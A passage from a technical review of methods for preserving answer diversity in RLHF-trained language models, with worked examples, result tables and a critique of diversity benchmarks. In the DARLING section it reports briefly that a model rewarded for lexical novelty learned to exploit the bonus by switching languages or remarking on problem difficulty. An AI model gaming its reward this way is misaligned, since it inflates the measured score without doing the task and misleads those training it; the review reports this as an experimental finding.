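3. If the token was the model's most likely choice, the bonus is zero. Otherwise, the bonus is half the distance between the predicted and the actual vector.
4. The program standardises the bonuses, multiplies them by a weight of 0.04 to 0.08 and adds them to the usual reward and KL penalty.
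5. It trains the small networks to predict better, so a continuation that the model uses often gradually stops earning a bonus.

Suppose a summary begins "My roommate steals my" and the model's most likely next token is "food". The model gets a bonus for writing "groceries" but not "food", and the bonus shrinks as the networks learn what follows "groceries". About 20% of tokens qualify for the bonus. When Sun and colleagues gave it to every token on TL;DR, variety stayed about the same, but the reward score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

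The table shows the results for the supervised model, ordinary RLHF and RLHF with the bonus, in that order. Each diversity score covers ten answers per prompt. The last column is the share of 50 comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the bonus-trained model's answers more diverse than those of ordinary RLHF.

| Task and model | Distinct-n | Embedding distance | Reward score | Win rate for diversity |
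|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.32 | −0.31 / 1.14 / 1.17 | 58% |
| TL;DR, Gemma 2B | 0.40 / 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.30 / 0.33 | −0.52 / 0.90 / 0.95 | 58% |
| TL;DR, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 2.32 / 3.33 / 3.49 | 56% |
| TL;DR, Gemma 7B | 0.36 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 2.02 / 2.02 | 46% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.35 / 0.22 / 0.24 | −0.03 / 1.00 / 0.97 | – |
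| UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.23 / 0.27 | −1.45 / −1.01 / −0.90 | – |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.59 / 1.35 / 1.43 | – |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma 7B | 0.21 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.63 / 0.62 | – |

On UltraFeedback, the diversity win rate averaged 62% across the four models. The bonus increased variety in every row at nearly the same reward, but variety in meaning increased only a little for summaries. On TL;DR, the bonus recovered only 6–18% of the embedding distance that RLHF had removed, compared with 17–48% on UltraFeedback. The bonus restored more of the variety in wording than in meaning, which might be expected because it rewards unlikely tokens one at a time and never compares two answers to the same prompt.

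Some of the new wording is also worse. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a Reddit user asks whether to take a master's degree in speech-language pathology. One bonus-trained summary contains the non-word "grearndschools", and another describes the user as interested in "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology".

The diversity scores are independent of the bonus, which counts in the method's favour. Quality is harder to judge because the reward scores come from the same reward model that PPO trained against. In another test, the reward model picked the best of ten summaries from each of the two Llama 3B models, and GPT-4o compared the picks for quality. It preferred the bonus-trained model's summary in 27 of 50 cases, which is too small a margin to show a difference. Picking the best of ten also helps the more varied model and hides any drop in its typical quality. MT-Bench scores are better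 evidence because GPT-4 gave them without such a selection. They rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10 in all four models.

Adding the test measures directly to the reward worked less well. Sun and colleagues also tried this technique, which comes from red teaming, with self-BLEU and embedding similarity. In all three TL;DR runs that rewarded low embedding similarity, answers to the same prompt were more similar than under ordinary RLHF. Sun and colleagues don't explain this result.

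The bonus adds little computation because it needs only the two small networks and no additional answers. It may still be no better than adjusting beta. Raising beta from 0.05 to 0.075 also increased variety, with some loss of reward. The bonus helped at both values, but two settings are too few to draw a trade-off curve.

### Multiplying quality by rarity

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) compares whole answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, start from GRPO and sample eight answers to each prompt. A classifier decides for every pair whether the two answers mean the same thing, and the program puts equivalent answers in one group. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven answers that fall outside its group. The program multiplies this by the reward model's score:

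$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{\text{number of other answers with a different meaning}}{n-1}$$

Suppose a request for a joke about programming produces the same joke about bugs five times, a joke about coffee twice and a joke about printers once. GRPO subtracts the average score from each answer's score, then makes the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

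| Joke | Copies | Reward | Reward minus average | Share that differs | Product | Product minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 5 | 0.9 | +0.05 | 3/7 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| Coffee | 2 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 6/7 | 0.69 | +0.19 |
| Printers | 1 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 7/7 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

Ordinary training would make the bug joke even more common, whereas DARLING reduces its share until the other jokes are about as common. If only the first two jokes existed and the bug joke had probability *p*, its average product would be 0.9(1 − *p*) and the coffee joke's would be 0.8*p*. These are equal when *p* is about 0.53, so training should settle near an even split. Without the diversity factor, the optimum at the beta of 0.001 used here would give the bug joke almost all the probability.

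Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in the Bradley-Terry model, but it changes the products in this formula. If the scores are negative, multiplying reverses the intended effect. A poor answer with a score of −2 gets −2 if it is unique and −0.86 if it is one of five copies, so the formula penalises the unique answer more.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts functionally different answers among ten samples. They measured creative quality with EQ-Bench, which gives models chess-style Elo ratings.

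| Model and training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | EQ-Bench rating | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and variety, and did so again in a test across sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The temperature test used a different reward model from the one in training, so DARLING's lead there doesn't simply come from fitting the reward model it was trained on.

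However, much of the lead in quality comes from another change. GRPO normally divides each score by the standard deviation within its group, but DARLING does not. When Li and colleagues removed the division from GRPO too, the smaller model's win rate rose to 52.6% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative prompts from Arena-Hard, close to DARLING's 68.8%. So the diversity factor added little to quality in these two tests. It did preserve variety, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 different answers.

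The diversity test is also closely related to the training signal. DARLING's classifier and NoveltyBench's were both trained on human judgements that NoveltyBench collected for 1,000 prompts. The classifiers are separate, but they may share errors that DARLING learns to exploit. On held-out pairs, DARLING's classifier agreed with people 78% of the time. At that rate, it would mislabel about six of the 28 pairs in a group of eight answers.

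In one published example, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need to hear the whole thought process. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification that the user had declined. The two Bellroy answers give different reasons, which Li and colleagues count in the method's favour, but they are the same answer for a user who wanted only a name.

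Mathematics is a cleaner test because the evaluation counts correct solutions and doesn't use the diversity classifier. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING had an accuracy of 26.9% with one attempt, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. With 128 attempts, the share of problems solved was 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO. The larger gain with many attempts suggests that the model trained with DARLING tried more approaches that could work.

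Li and colleagues also replaced the meaning classifier with a count of four-word phrases that no other answer contained. In chat, quality stayed about the same, but the number of different answers fell to 3.59. In mathematics, the model learned to exploit the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, which would also raise a lexical diversity score. Its accuracy with one attempt fell below GRPO's.

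DARLING samples no more answers per prompt than its GRPO baseline, but online training takes a lot of compute with either method. Ten passes through 10,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt in each pass, require generating 800,000 answers. The chat runs used eight H200 GPUs for the smaller model and 32 for the larger one.

### GDPO and sampling in proportion to reward

An earlier method, *GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024), was designed to spread probability over good answers without measuring how they differ. It used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, their target probabilities are 75% and 25%.

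A GFlowNet models text generation as flow through a branching tree. The flow starts at the prompt and divides at each token, and the amount that reaches a finished answer should equal that answer's reward. For each token, the loss squares the log of the ratio between the flow before it and the flow after it. GDPO's reward combines the reference model's probabilities with the preference label at the end of the answer, so GDPO needs no separate reward model or new samples.

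Sampling in proportion to a reward does not by itself guarantee variety. A GFlowNet whose reward was proportional to the RLHF optimum π* would have the same narrow target as RLHF. Any gain in variety from GDPO must come from its choice of reward or from how its loss behaves in training.

Unlike many later papers, Kwon and colleagues compared their method with DPO at higher temperatures. These are the results on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 100:

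| Method and temperature | Win rate | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.0 | 51.8% | 35.3 |
| DPO, 1.2 | 46.7% | 42.8 |
| DPO, 1.5 | 20.6% | 50.8 |
| GDPO, 1.0 | 43.7% | 69.0 |

GDPO's replies were far more varied than DPO's at a roughly similar win rate, but GDPO's win rate has a standard error of nine points, so the loss of quality could be small or large. The distance of 69 is also a little suspicious, because summaries of different Reddit posts were 73 apart on this scale in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. The datasets differ, but some of GDPO's replies may have had little to do with the request. GDPO generally did worse than other methods on TL;DR, and the largest model in the study had only 2.7 billion parameters.

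### Choosing the unusual good answer

DPO learns from pairs of answers, so another way to encourage variety is to change which answers are paired. In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues sample several answers from the model and score them with a reward model. They put answers in the top ρ percent of the score range into one pool and those in the bottom ρ percent into another, where ρ is an adjustable setting. They then use the ordinary DPO loss to train the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the top pool over the most common one in the bottom pool.

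A rare answer can be one with a low probability under the model, one with uncommon words, or one that a judge model picks as different. Suppose someone asks what to give a friend who loves cooking, ρ is 30%, and the program uses the model's probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chef's knife | 0.95 | 30% | good |
| A cast-iron pan | 0.90 | 12% | good |
| A kit for growing mushrooms | 0.80 | 2% | good |
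| A gift card | 0.50 | 8% | neither |
| Something for the kitchen | 0.30 | 25% | poor |
| A wok full of soil | 0.15 | 0.1% | poor |

The rewards span 0.80, and 30% of that is 0.24, so the good pool starts at 0.71 and the poor pool ends at 0.39. DivPO trains the model to prefer the mushroom kit to "something for the kitchen". Ordinary DPO, which pairs the best answer with the worst, would train it to prefer the knife to the wok full of soil. That would make the most common answer even more likely and push down one the model hardly ever gives, which can cause squeezing. DivPO pushes down a common answer, so it may preserve variety partly by avoiding squeezing.

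If ρ is zero, DivPO becomes ordinary DPO. At 50%, every answer falls into one of the two pools, and an answer just above the median can be chosen because it is rare.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on random character descriptions in a fixed format. They gave every correctly formatted answer the same reward, so the method chose pairs by rarity alone. The diversity score is the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over first name, city and occupation. It was 20% with DPO and 45–46% with DivPO. When the model generated fresh answers during training, DPO scored 9% and DivPO scored up to 54%. The abstract describes this second result as "45.6% more diverse", but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and diversity was more than six times as high.

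This test favours DivPO because one version of the method selected descriptions with uncommon names, cities or occupations, and the evaluation counted different names, cities and occupations. When trained without fresh answers, though, that version nearly matched DPO in quality, with 98.7% valid answers compared with 99.3%.

In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's beta and the original model's temperature, and neither model was more diverse than DivPO at equal quality. This compares the trade-offs between diversity and quality fairly, although the quality score came from the same reward model that had sorted the training answers.

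Most of the extra variety in DivPO's word lists disappeared when the original Llama model, which had no DivPO training, used each method's lists to write 16 one-paragraph stories per title. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more different words than those based on DPO's (814 against 708), and their reward was 2.3% lower.

On general instruction following, the abstract reports 46.2% more diversity than DPO and a 2.4% better win rate. Other groups have found smaller benefits. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DivPO, the number of different answers fell from 5.28 to 4.34, still well above GRPO's 2.08. A later comparison on three models found no gain over the starting model. Both studies used new implementations and different prompts, so they don't contradict the original experiments, but they suggest that DivPO mostly limits further loss of diversity in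 general chat.

### Bringing back answers from the base model

DivPO can select only from answers that the current model gives. If all ten samples contain the same idea, there is no unusual one to prefer. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduces REDIPO, which takes the missing ideas from the base model. The base model usually produces more varied but less usable text.

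For each of about 5,500 prompts, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruction-tuned model. The tuned model then rewrote each base answer in its own style, with instructions to keep the subject, facts and point of view. One researcher checked 30 rewrites per model and found that 28 kept the topic at least partly for Olmo 3 7B, 26 for Llama 3.1 8B and 21 for Qwen3 4B, whose base answers were sometimes empty or incoherent.

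Filtering removed most of the answers. GPT-5.4 nano discarded unsafe answers, and a reward model discarded any that scored below 85% of the tuned model's average for the same prompt. Each prompt needed at least ten remaining answers, including two from the base model. For Llama, filtering reduced about 176,000 answers to 71,000, and only 1,925 prompts yielded pairs.

The remaining answers get a diversity score based on their nearest neighbour in embedding space:

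$$D(y_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

An answer with one near-copy has a *D* close to zero, even if it is very different from all the other answers. The program pairs answers whose reward scores differ by no more than 6, labels the one with the higher *D* as preferred, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in *D*. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

Pairs within that limit can still differ greatly in quality. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 6 means that the better answer would win 99.8% of comparisons, compared with 73% for a gap of 1. Samuel and colleagues also tested a limit of 1 on Olmo. The number of different answers still rose from 5.57 to 6.93, compared with 7.43 at a limit of 6, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the looser limit.

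The table compares each instruction-tuned model before and after REDIPO. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Test | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers out of 10 (NoveltyBench) | 2.56 → 6.00 | 5.57 → 7.43 | 5.16 → 7.42 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.45 → 7.04 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 6.48 → 6.59 |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 81.7% → 81.2% | 82.3% → 84.3% | 74.3% → 68.4% |
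| Arena-Hard | 28.8% → 28.5% | 14.0% → 14.0% | 19.3% → 18.6% |
| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 4.2% → 2.9% | 10.4% → 8.3% | 22.5% → 19.2% |

REDIPO recovered 55–72% of the difference in variety between the tuned and base models. In the same experiments, DivPO produced 2.57, 5.23 and 4.97 different answers. System prompts asking for unusual answers slightly raised the three scores, to 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21.

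The training score and the test are reasonably separate. REDIPO optimises distances between OpenAI embeddings, while NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained on human judgements. The quality and safety tests don't reuse the filters either. However, all the NoveltyBench results come from sampling at a temperature of 1, so they don't show how much variety a higher temperature would have added.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that instruction following is "largely preserved". This is true for Qwen and Olmo, but Llama's IFEval score fell by six points, slightly more than sampling error would explain. Plain DPO and DivPO lowered it more, to 64.5% and 60.4%, so this training data or setup may suit Llama badly.

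The falls in the rate of harmful answers are within the margin of error, so the evidence supports only the claim that REDIPO did not reduce safety on direct requests. That is still useful, because plain DPO on the same prompts raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 36.7%. The tests didn't include jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request.

In ablations on Olmo, pairing the filtered answers at random gave only 5.76 different answers, barely more than before training, and using base answers without rewriting them gave 6.64. Removing the quality filter hardly reduced variety (7.21), and its effect on MT-Bench was too small to distinguish from noise.

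Training with REDIPO takes little compute, but the method requires a lot of preparation. Each training run took at most about five hours on one L40S GPU. Before training, the models had to write 176,000 answers and rewrite half of them, and commercial models checked the answers for safety and computed the embeddings. The method also requires access to the base model, which many developers of closed models don't provide.

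### Training on several successful choices

Even with well-chosen pairs, DPO has to label one of two good answers as the loser. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* by setting a target for the relative odds of each pair of successful answers. They work with agents that take a series of actions, such as finding and buying a product on a website.

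Their program returns to a point in the middle of a successful attempt and asks a stronger model for different next actions. The stronger model carries each one through to the end, which shows whether it can succeed. For successful actions, the target is

$$q(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

If the reference model chooses one successful action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the square roots of those probabilities are in a ratio of three to one, so the target is 75% and 25%. An α of 1 would preserve the original split, and an α of 0 would make it even. Pairs with one successful and one failed action still use the ordinary DPO loss.

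Ko and colleagues report that their method achieved the best combination of success and variety among those they compared, including two versions of DivPO, in two simulated games and a shopping task. All the methods trained on the same branches, so the loss accounts for the difference. Training on branches instead of separate attempts also raised the success rate in the two games, by 5 and 16 percentage points with their loss and by 8 and 16 points with ordinary DPO.

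The main diversity measure is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. It doesn't count failures as variety, but it combines success and variety in one number. A model that succeeds in four of ten attempts, using a different strategy each time, scores 0.4, and so does a model that succeeds in all ten using four strategies. Readers therefore also need the success rate to interpret the score.

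Exploring the branches takes most of the compute, because a model with 122 billion parameters must finish every attempt, while the model being trained has 1.7 billion. The method also requires returning to an earlier state and checking whether an attempt succeeded. A dialogue can be resumed from an earlier state, but its success can rarely be checked, so applying the method to open-ended answers would require a reward model or a judge to decide which ones count as successes.

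## Which benchmarks reveal a loss of diversity

Most benchmarks score only one answer per prompt, so they can't detect a loss of per-input diversity. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two machine learning conferences and found that over 90% scored a single answer or the best of several. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the usual win rates on HH-RLHF and TL;DR all work this way.

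### Why one answer is not enough

A win rate averages over single answers, whereas diversity depends on pairs. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the judge prefers answer *y* to the reference answer. For one prompt, the expected win rate *W* and the collision probability *C* (the chance that two samples match) are

$$W=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,w(x,y),\qquad C=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)^2$$

If a model has ten answers that each win 70% of the time, *W* is 0.7 whether the model always gives the same one (*C* = 1) or chooses evenly among all ten (*C* = 0.1). Estimating *W* takes only one sample, but estimating *C* takes at least two from the same prompt. When Karouzos and colleagues tested final Olmo 3 models on stories, the models beat the base model more than 97% of the time, even though embedding distance had fallen by 63%.

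A test that draws more samples is also more likely to find rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 10 samples, 56% in 16 and 92% in 50.

### Summaries, dialogues and instructions

Of the common datasets, TL;DR shows a loss of diversity most clearly when a model writes many answers per prompt. Summaries are short, which limits the effect of length, and most posts have many valid summaries. But TL;DR covers only one narrow task. In the Olmo 3 study, DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model's news summaries than from its summaries of Reddit posts, so TL;DR can understate the loss even for summarisation. Each post also has only one human summary, so the dataset can't show how much several people's summaries would differ.

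Diversity results on HH-RLHF are harder to interpret because the dataset mixes ordinary requests with harmful ones, which developers want the model to refuse consistently. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 8 of 16 samples and complies in the other 8. If the embedding distance is 0.1 between two refusals, 0.3 between two compliant answers and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer, the average distance is 0.52. If the model refuses all 16 times after safety training, the average drops to 0.10, so measured diversity falls by about 80% even though the only change is that the model has become safer.

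Scoring harmful and harmless prompts separately solves this problem. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They used separate test sets to measure how often each model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. They also scored whether refusals offered a safe alternative, since variation there can be useful even when the decision to refuse should stay the same.

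Instruction sets mix questions that have one right answer with requests that have many. The instructions in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) come from the 52,000 in Alpaca. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduces two of them, one asking which shape has five sides and five angles and the other asking for the verb and its tense in "She played the piano." Preference training should not change how varied the correct answers to these are.

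When a benchmark mixes open-ended problems with questions that have one correct answer, average diversity can rise while useful variety falls. When Jain and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on UltraFeedback, its answers became less varied for open-ended problems but more varied for questions with one correct answer. On a test with equal numbers of both, the average number of different answers out of five would have risen from 2.07 to 2.72.

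Averaging different diversity measures can also hide differences between training methods. Janiak and colleagues averaged EAD, embedding distance and an NLI measure into one score, which was similar for all the methods, even though embedding distance alone differed between them.

### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench uses only prompts to which people would give varied answers, 1,100 in total. The researchers wrote 100 of them, covering random choices, factual questions with many correct answers, creative writing and opinions. GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from WildChat, choosing requests that allow varied answers. On a sample of 100 prompts, its selections agreed with human labels 85% of the time.

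Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and a classifier sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if a user who had read one would gain little from the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as a new story. The classifier compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group, and the answer starts a new group if none matches. The first score is the number of groups.

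The second score, utility, also takes quality and order into account. It assumes that after each answer, the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so each answer gets 0.8 times the weight of the one before. With weights *w_i* that sum to one, the score for ten answers is

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{10}w_i\,n_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{0.8^{\,i-1}}{1+0.8+\cdots+0.8^{9}}$$

Here *n_i* is 1 if answer *i* starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and *u_i* is its quality from 1 to 10, based on a reward model's score. A model that gives one perfect answer ten times scores only 2.24. A model that gives two different answers, both of quality 8, scores 3.2 if the second answer first appears on the second attempt, but 2.4 if it first appears on the sixth.

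The original test covered 20 models, of which these are a selection:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models gave the most varied answers, but the utility scores suggest that many of Llama 1B's answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B scored highest on utility, perhaps partly because the reward model is also built on Gemma 2.

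For comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five published GPT-4o answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single person would probably also repeat one recommendation. The comparison therefore makes sense only if a model should represent a population. The three models in this part of the study roughly matched human variety when given their earlier answers and asked for a different one. Rephrasing the prompt or requesting novelty in a system prompt helped little.

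The classifier is the weak point. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but on 71% according to an appendix. If 20% of its classifications were wrong at random, a model that gave the same answer ten times would score about 2.0 instead of 1, and a model that gave ten different answers would score about 5.5 instead of 10. The measured scores extend beyond that range, from 1.76 to 6.74, so the real errors can't be that random, but they probably still compress the scale.

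In Jain and colleagues' small study of human judgements, the classifier's verdicts correlated at 0.60 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. For questions with several correct answers, which NoveltyBench includes, the correlation was only 0.13, although that figure is based on 15 pairs.

Measurements of the same model by different groups give some idea of the benchmark's reliability. Three groups agreed closely on Llama 3.1 8B, getting 5.16, 5.24 and 5.28 different answers, but two groups got 2.49 and 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B. A difference of half an answer between papers may therefore come from the set-up, so researchers should run the baseline themselves.

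### Infinity-Chat and the "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that people sent to ChatGPT. To test diversity, Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each of 100 requests from the collection 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then compared the answers by embedding similarity, both within each model and between models.

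When the same model answered a request several times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues call this repetition within models and similarity between them an "Artificial Hivemind".

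A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs don't share a topic. The revised paper describes them as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison using the original answers of 43 models. It compares pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling rule meant to increase diversity. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

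This also changes how to read embedding distances. Suppose that answers with the same idea have an average similarity of 0.90 and answers with different ideas 0.71. An average similarity of 0.805 across all pairs would then mean that half of them share an idea. The average distance could only range from 0.10 to 0.29, so a fall from 0.29 to 0.20 would remove almost half of the variety in ideas, even though it looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

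Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example, a plot in which metaphors about time seem to form two clusters, "river" and "weaver". When a language model labelled the original answers by their text, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The answers were therefore highly concentrated around one image, and the rest were spread across many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

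Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most submissions came from language models. The missing baseline matters less for measuring the effect of training, because the model's own earlier checkpoint can take its place. Fortier and colleagues used Infinity-Chat to compare checkpoints this way. The topic and format of a request affect how similar the responses are at every stage of training, so they can't by themselves explain a rise in similarity from one stage to the next.

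Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and model judges agreed less with people on answers that were similar in quality or that people disagreed about. Part of this drop is statistical, because even an accurate judge's scores will correlate weakly with the human averages if all the answers in a subset have nearly the same true quality.

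### Tests of newer models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 models on metaphors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original study, so there is no sign that newer models have solved the problem. An embedding measure alone would have overstated the benefit of asking for startling or unconventional imagery. These prompts increased the spread of the embeddings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

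In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". In 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. The people were American undergraduates listing several examples around 2004, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. People's answers were less varied than the models' in one category, countries, where 66% of people named the United States.

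The census distinguishes variety across models from variety across repeated runs of one model. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, and both choices were unusual among the models. Its answers add variety to the field as a whole, but a user who asks it for a fruit eight times still gets the same one each time.

When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the answers from 47 of the 105 models remained as varied as before, including those from every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. A temperature sweep on such models may therefore not show the effect of temperature. Of 25 models that let users turn off reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

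*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compares 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Infinity-Chat requests, the average distance between answers from different providers' models fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. On a creativity test of unusual uses for everyday objects, it fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. Because each model answered each prompt once, the study can measure whether models are growing more alike, but not whether any one model repeats itself more.

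*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares teaching materials from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with human work. Asking the models for diversity made their materials more varied, but average embedding similarity was still 27% higher than for human work, and self-BLEU was 66% higher. In mathematics problems, part of the drop in self-BLEU came from changing the numbers.

### The benchmarks compared

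| Benchmark | Usual protocol | What it can show | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions, one answer each | Alignment quality | Judges favour long answers |
| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions, one answer per turn | Alignment quality | Few questions, so small differences are noise |
| TL;DR | One summary per post for win rates, about 10–16 for diversity | Per-input diversity with little effect of length | One narrow task |
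| HH-RLHF | One reply for win rates, up to 25 for diversity | Diversity on ordinary requests, if harmful ones have a separate score | Consistent refusals look like diversity loss |
| AlpacaFarm, UltraFeedback | One answer for win rates, 5–16 for diversity | Diversity by type of prompt | Factual and open prompts share one average |
| NoveltyBench | 1,100 prompts, 10 answers each | Number of functionally different answers, and their quality | Classifier errors |
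| Infinity-Chat | 100 prompts, 50 answers each | Repetition within a model and similarity between models | Answers to one prompt are similar even when their ideas differ |
| One-Word Census | 96 prompts, 8 answers each | Exact repetition and agreement between models | Says nothing about longer answers |

Jain and colleagues note that NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat also leave out questions with one correct answer. A training method that makes a model guess more on factual questions would therefore not lower the model's score on either benchmark.

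### How precise is a win rate?

TBPO's tests on HH and TL;DR used 200 prompts each, a common size. If a model wins 90% of its comparisons on 200 prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}}\approx0.021$$

or about two percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. If a second model wins 93% on another 200 prompts, the difference of three points has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same prompts helps. If the second model wins on 10 prompts where the first loses, and loses on 4 where the first wins, the difference is still three points but its standard error is 1.9. Getting the error of a single win rate down to one point would take 900 prompts.

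Extra answers to the same prompts reduce the standard error less than extra prompts do. Suppose a model always wins on 80% of prompts and wins half the time on the rest, again averaging 90%. Going from one answer to 16 on each of 200 prompts lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.5. With one answer to each of 3,200 prompts, it would be 0.5. Measuring diversity requires several answers per prompt, but researchers shouldn't treat 3,200 answers to 200 prompts as 3,200 independent results.

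These errors cover only the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, not differences between training runs.

### A minimum protocol

The following would let readers judge quality, diversity and stability together:

1. Use at least 200 prompts of each of three kinds (open-ended requests, questions with one correct answer, and harmful requests) and report each kind separately.
2. Test the reference model, the new method and a tuned baseline with the same chat template. Sample 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, and add a temperature sweep for the baseline.
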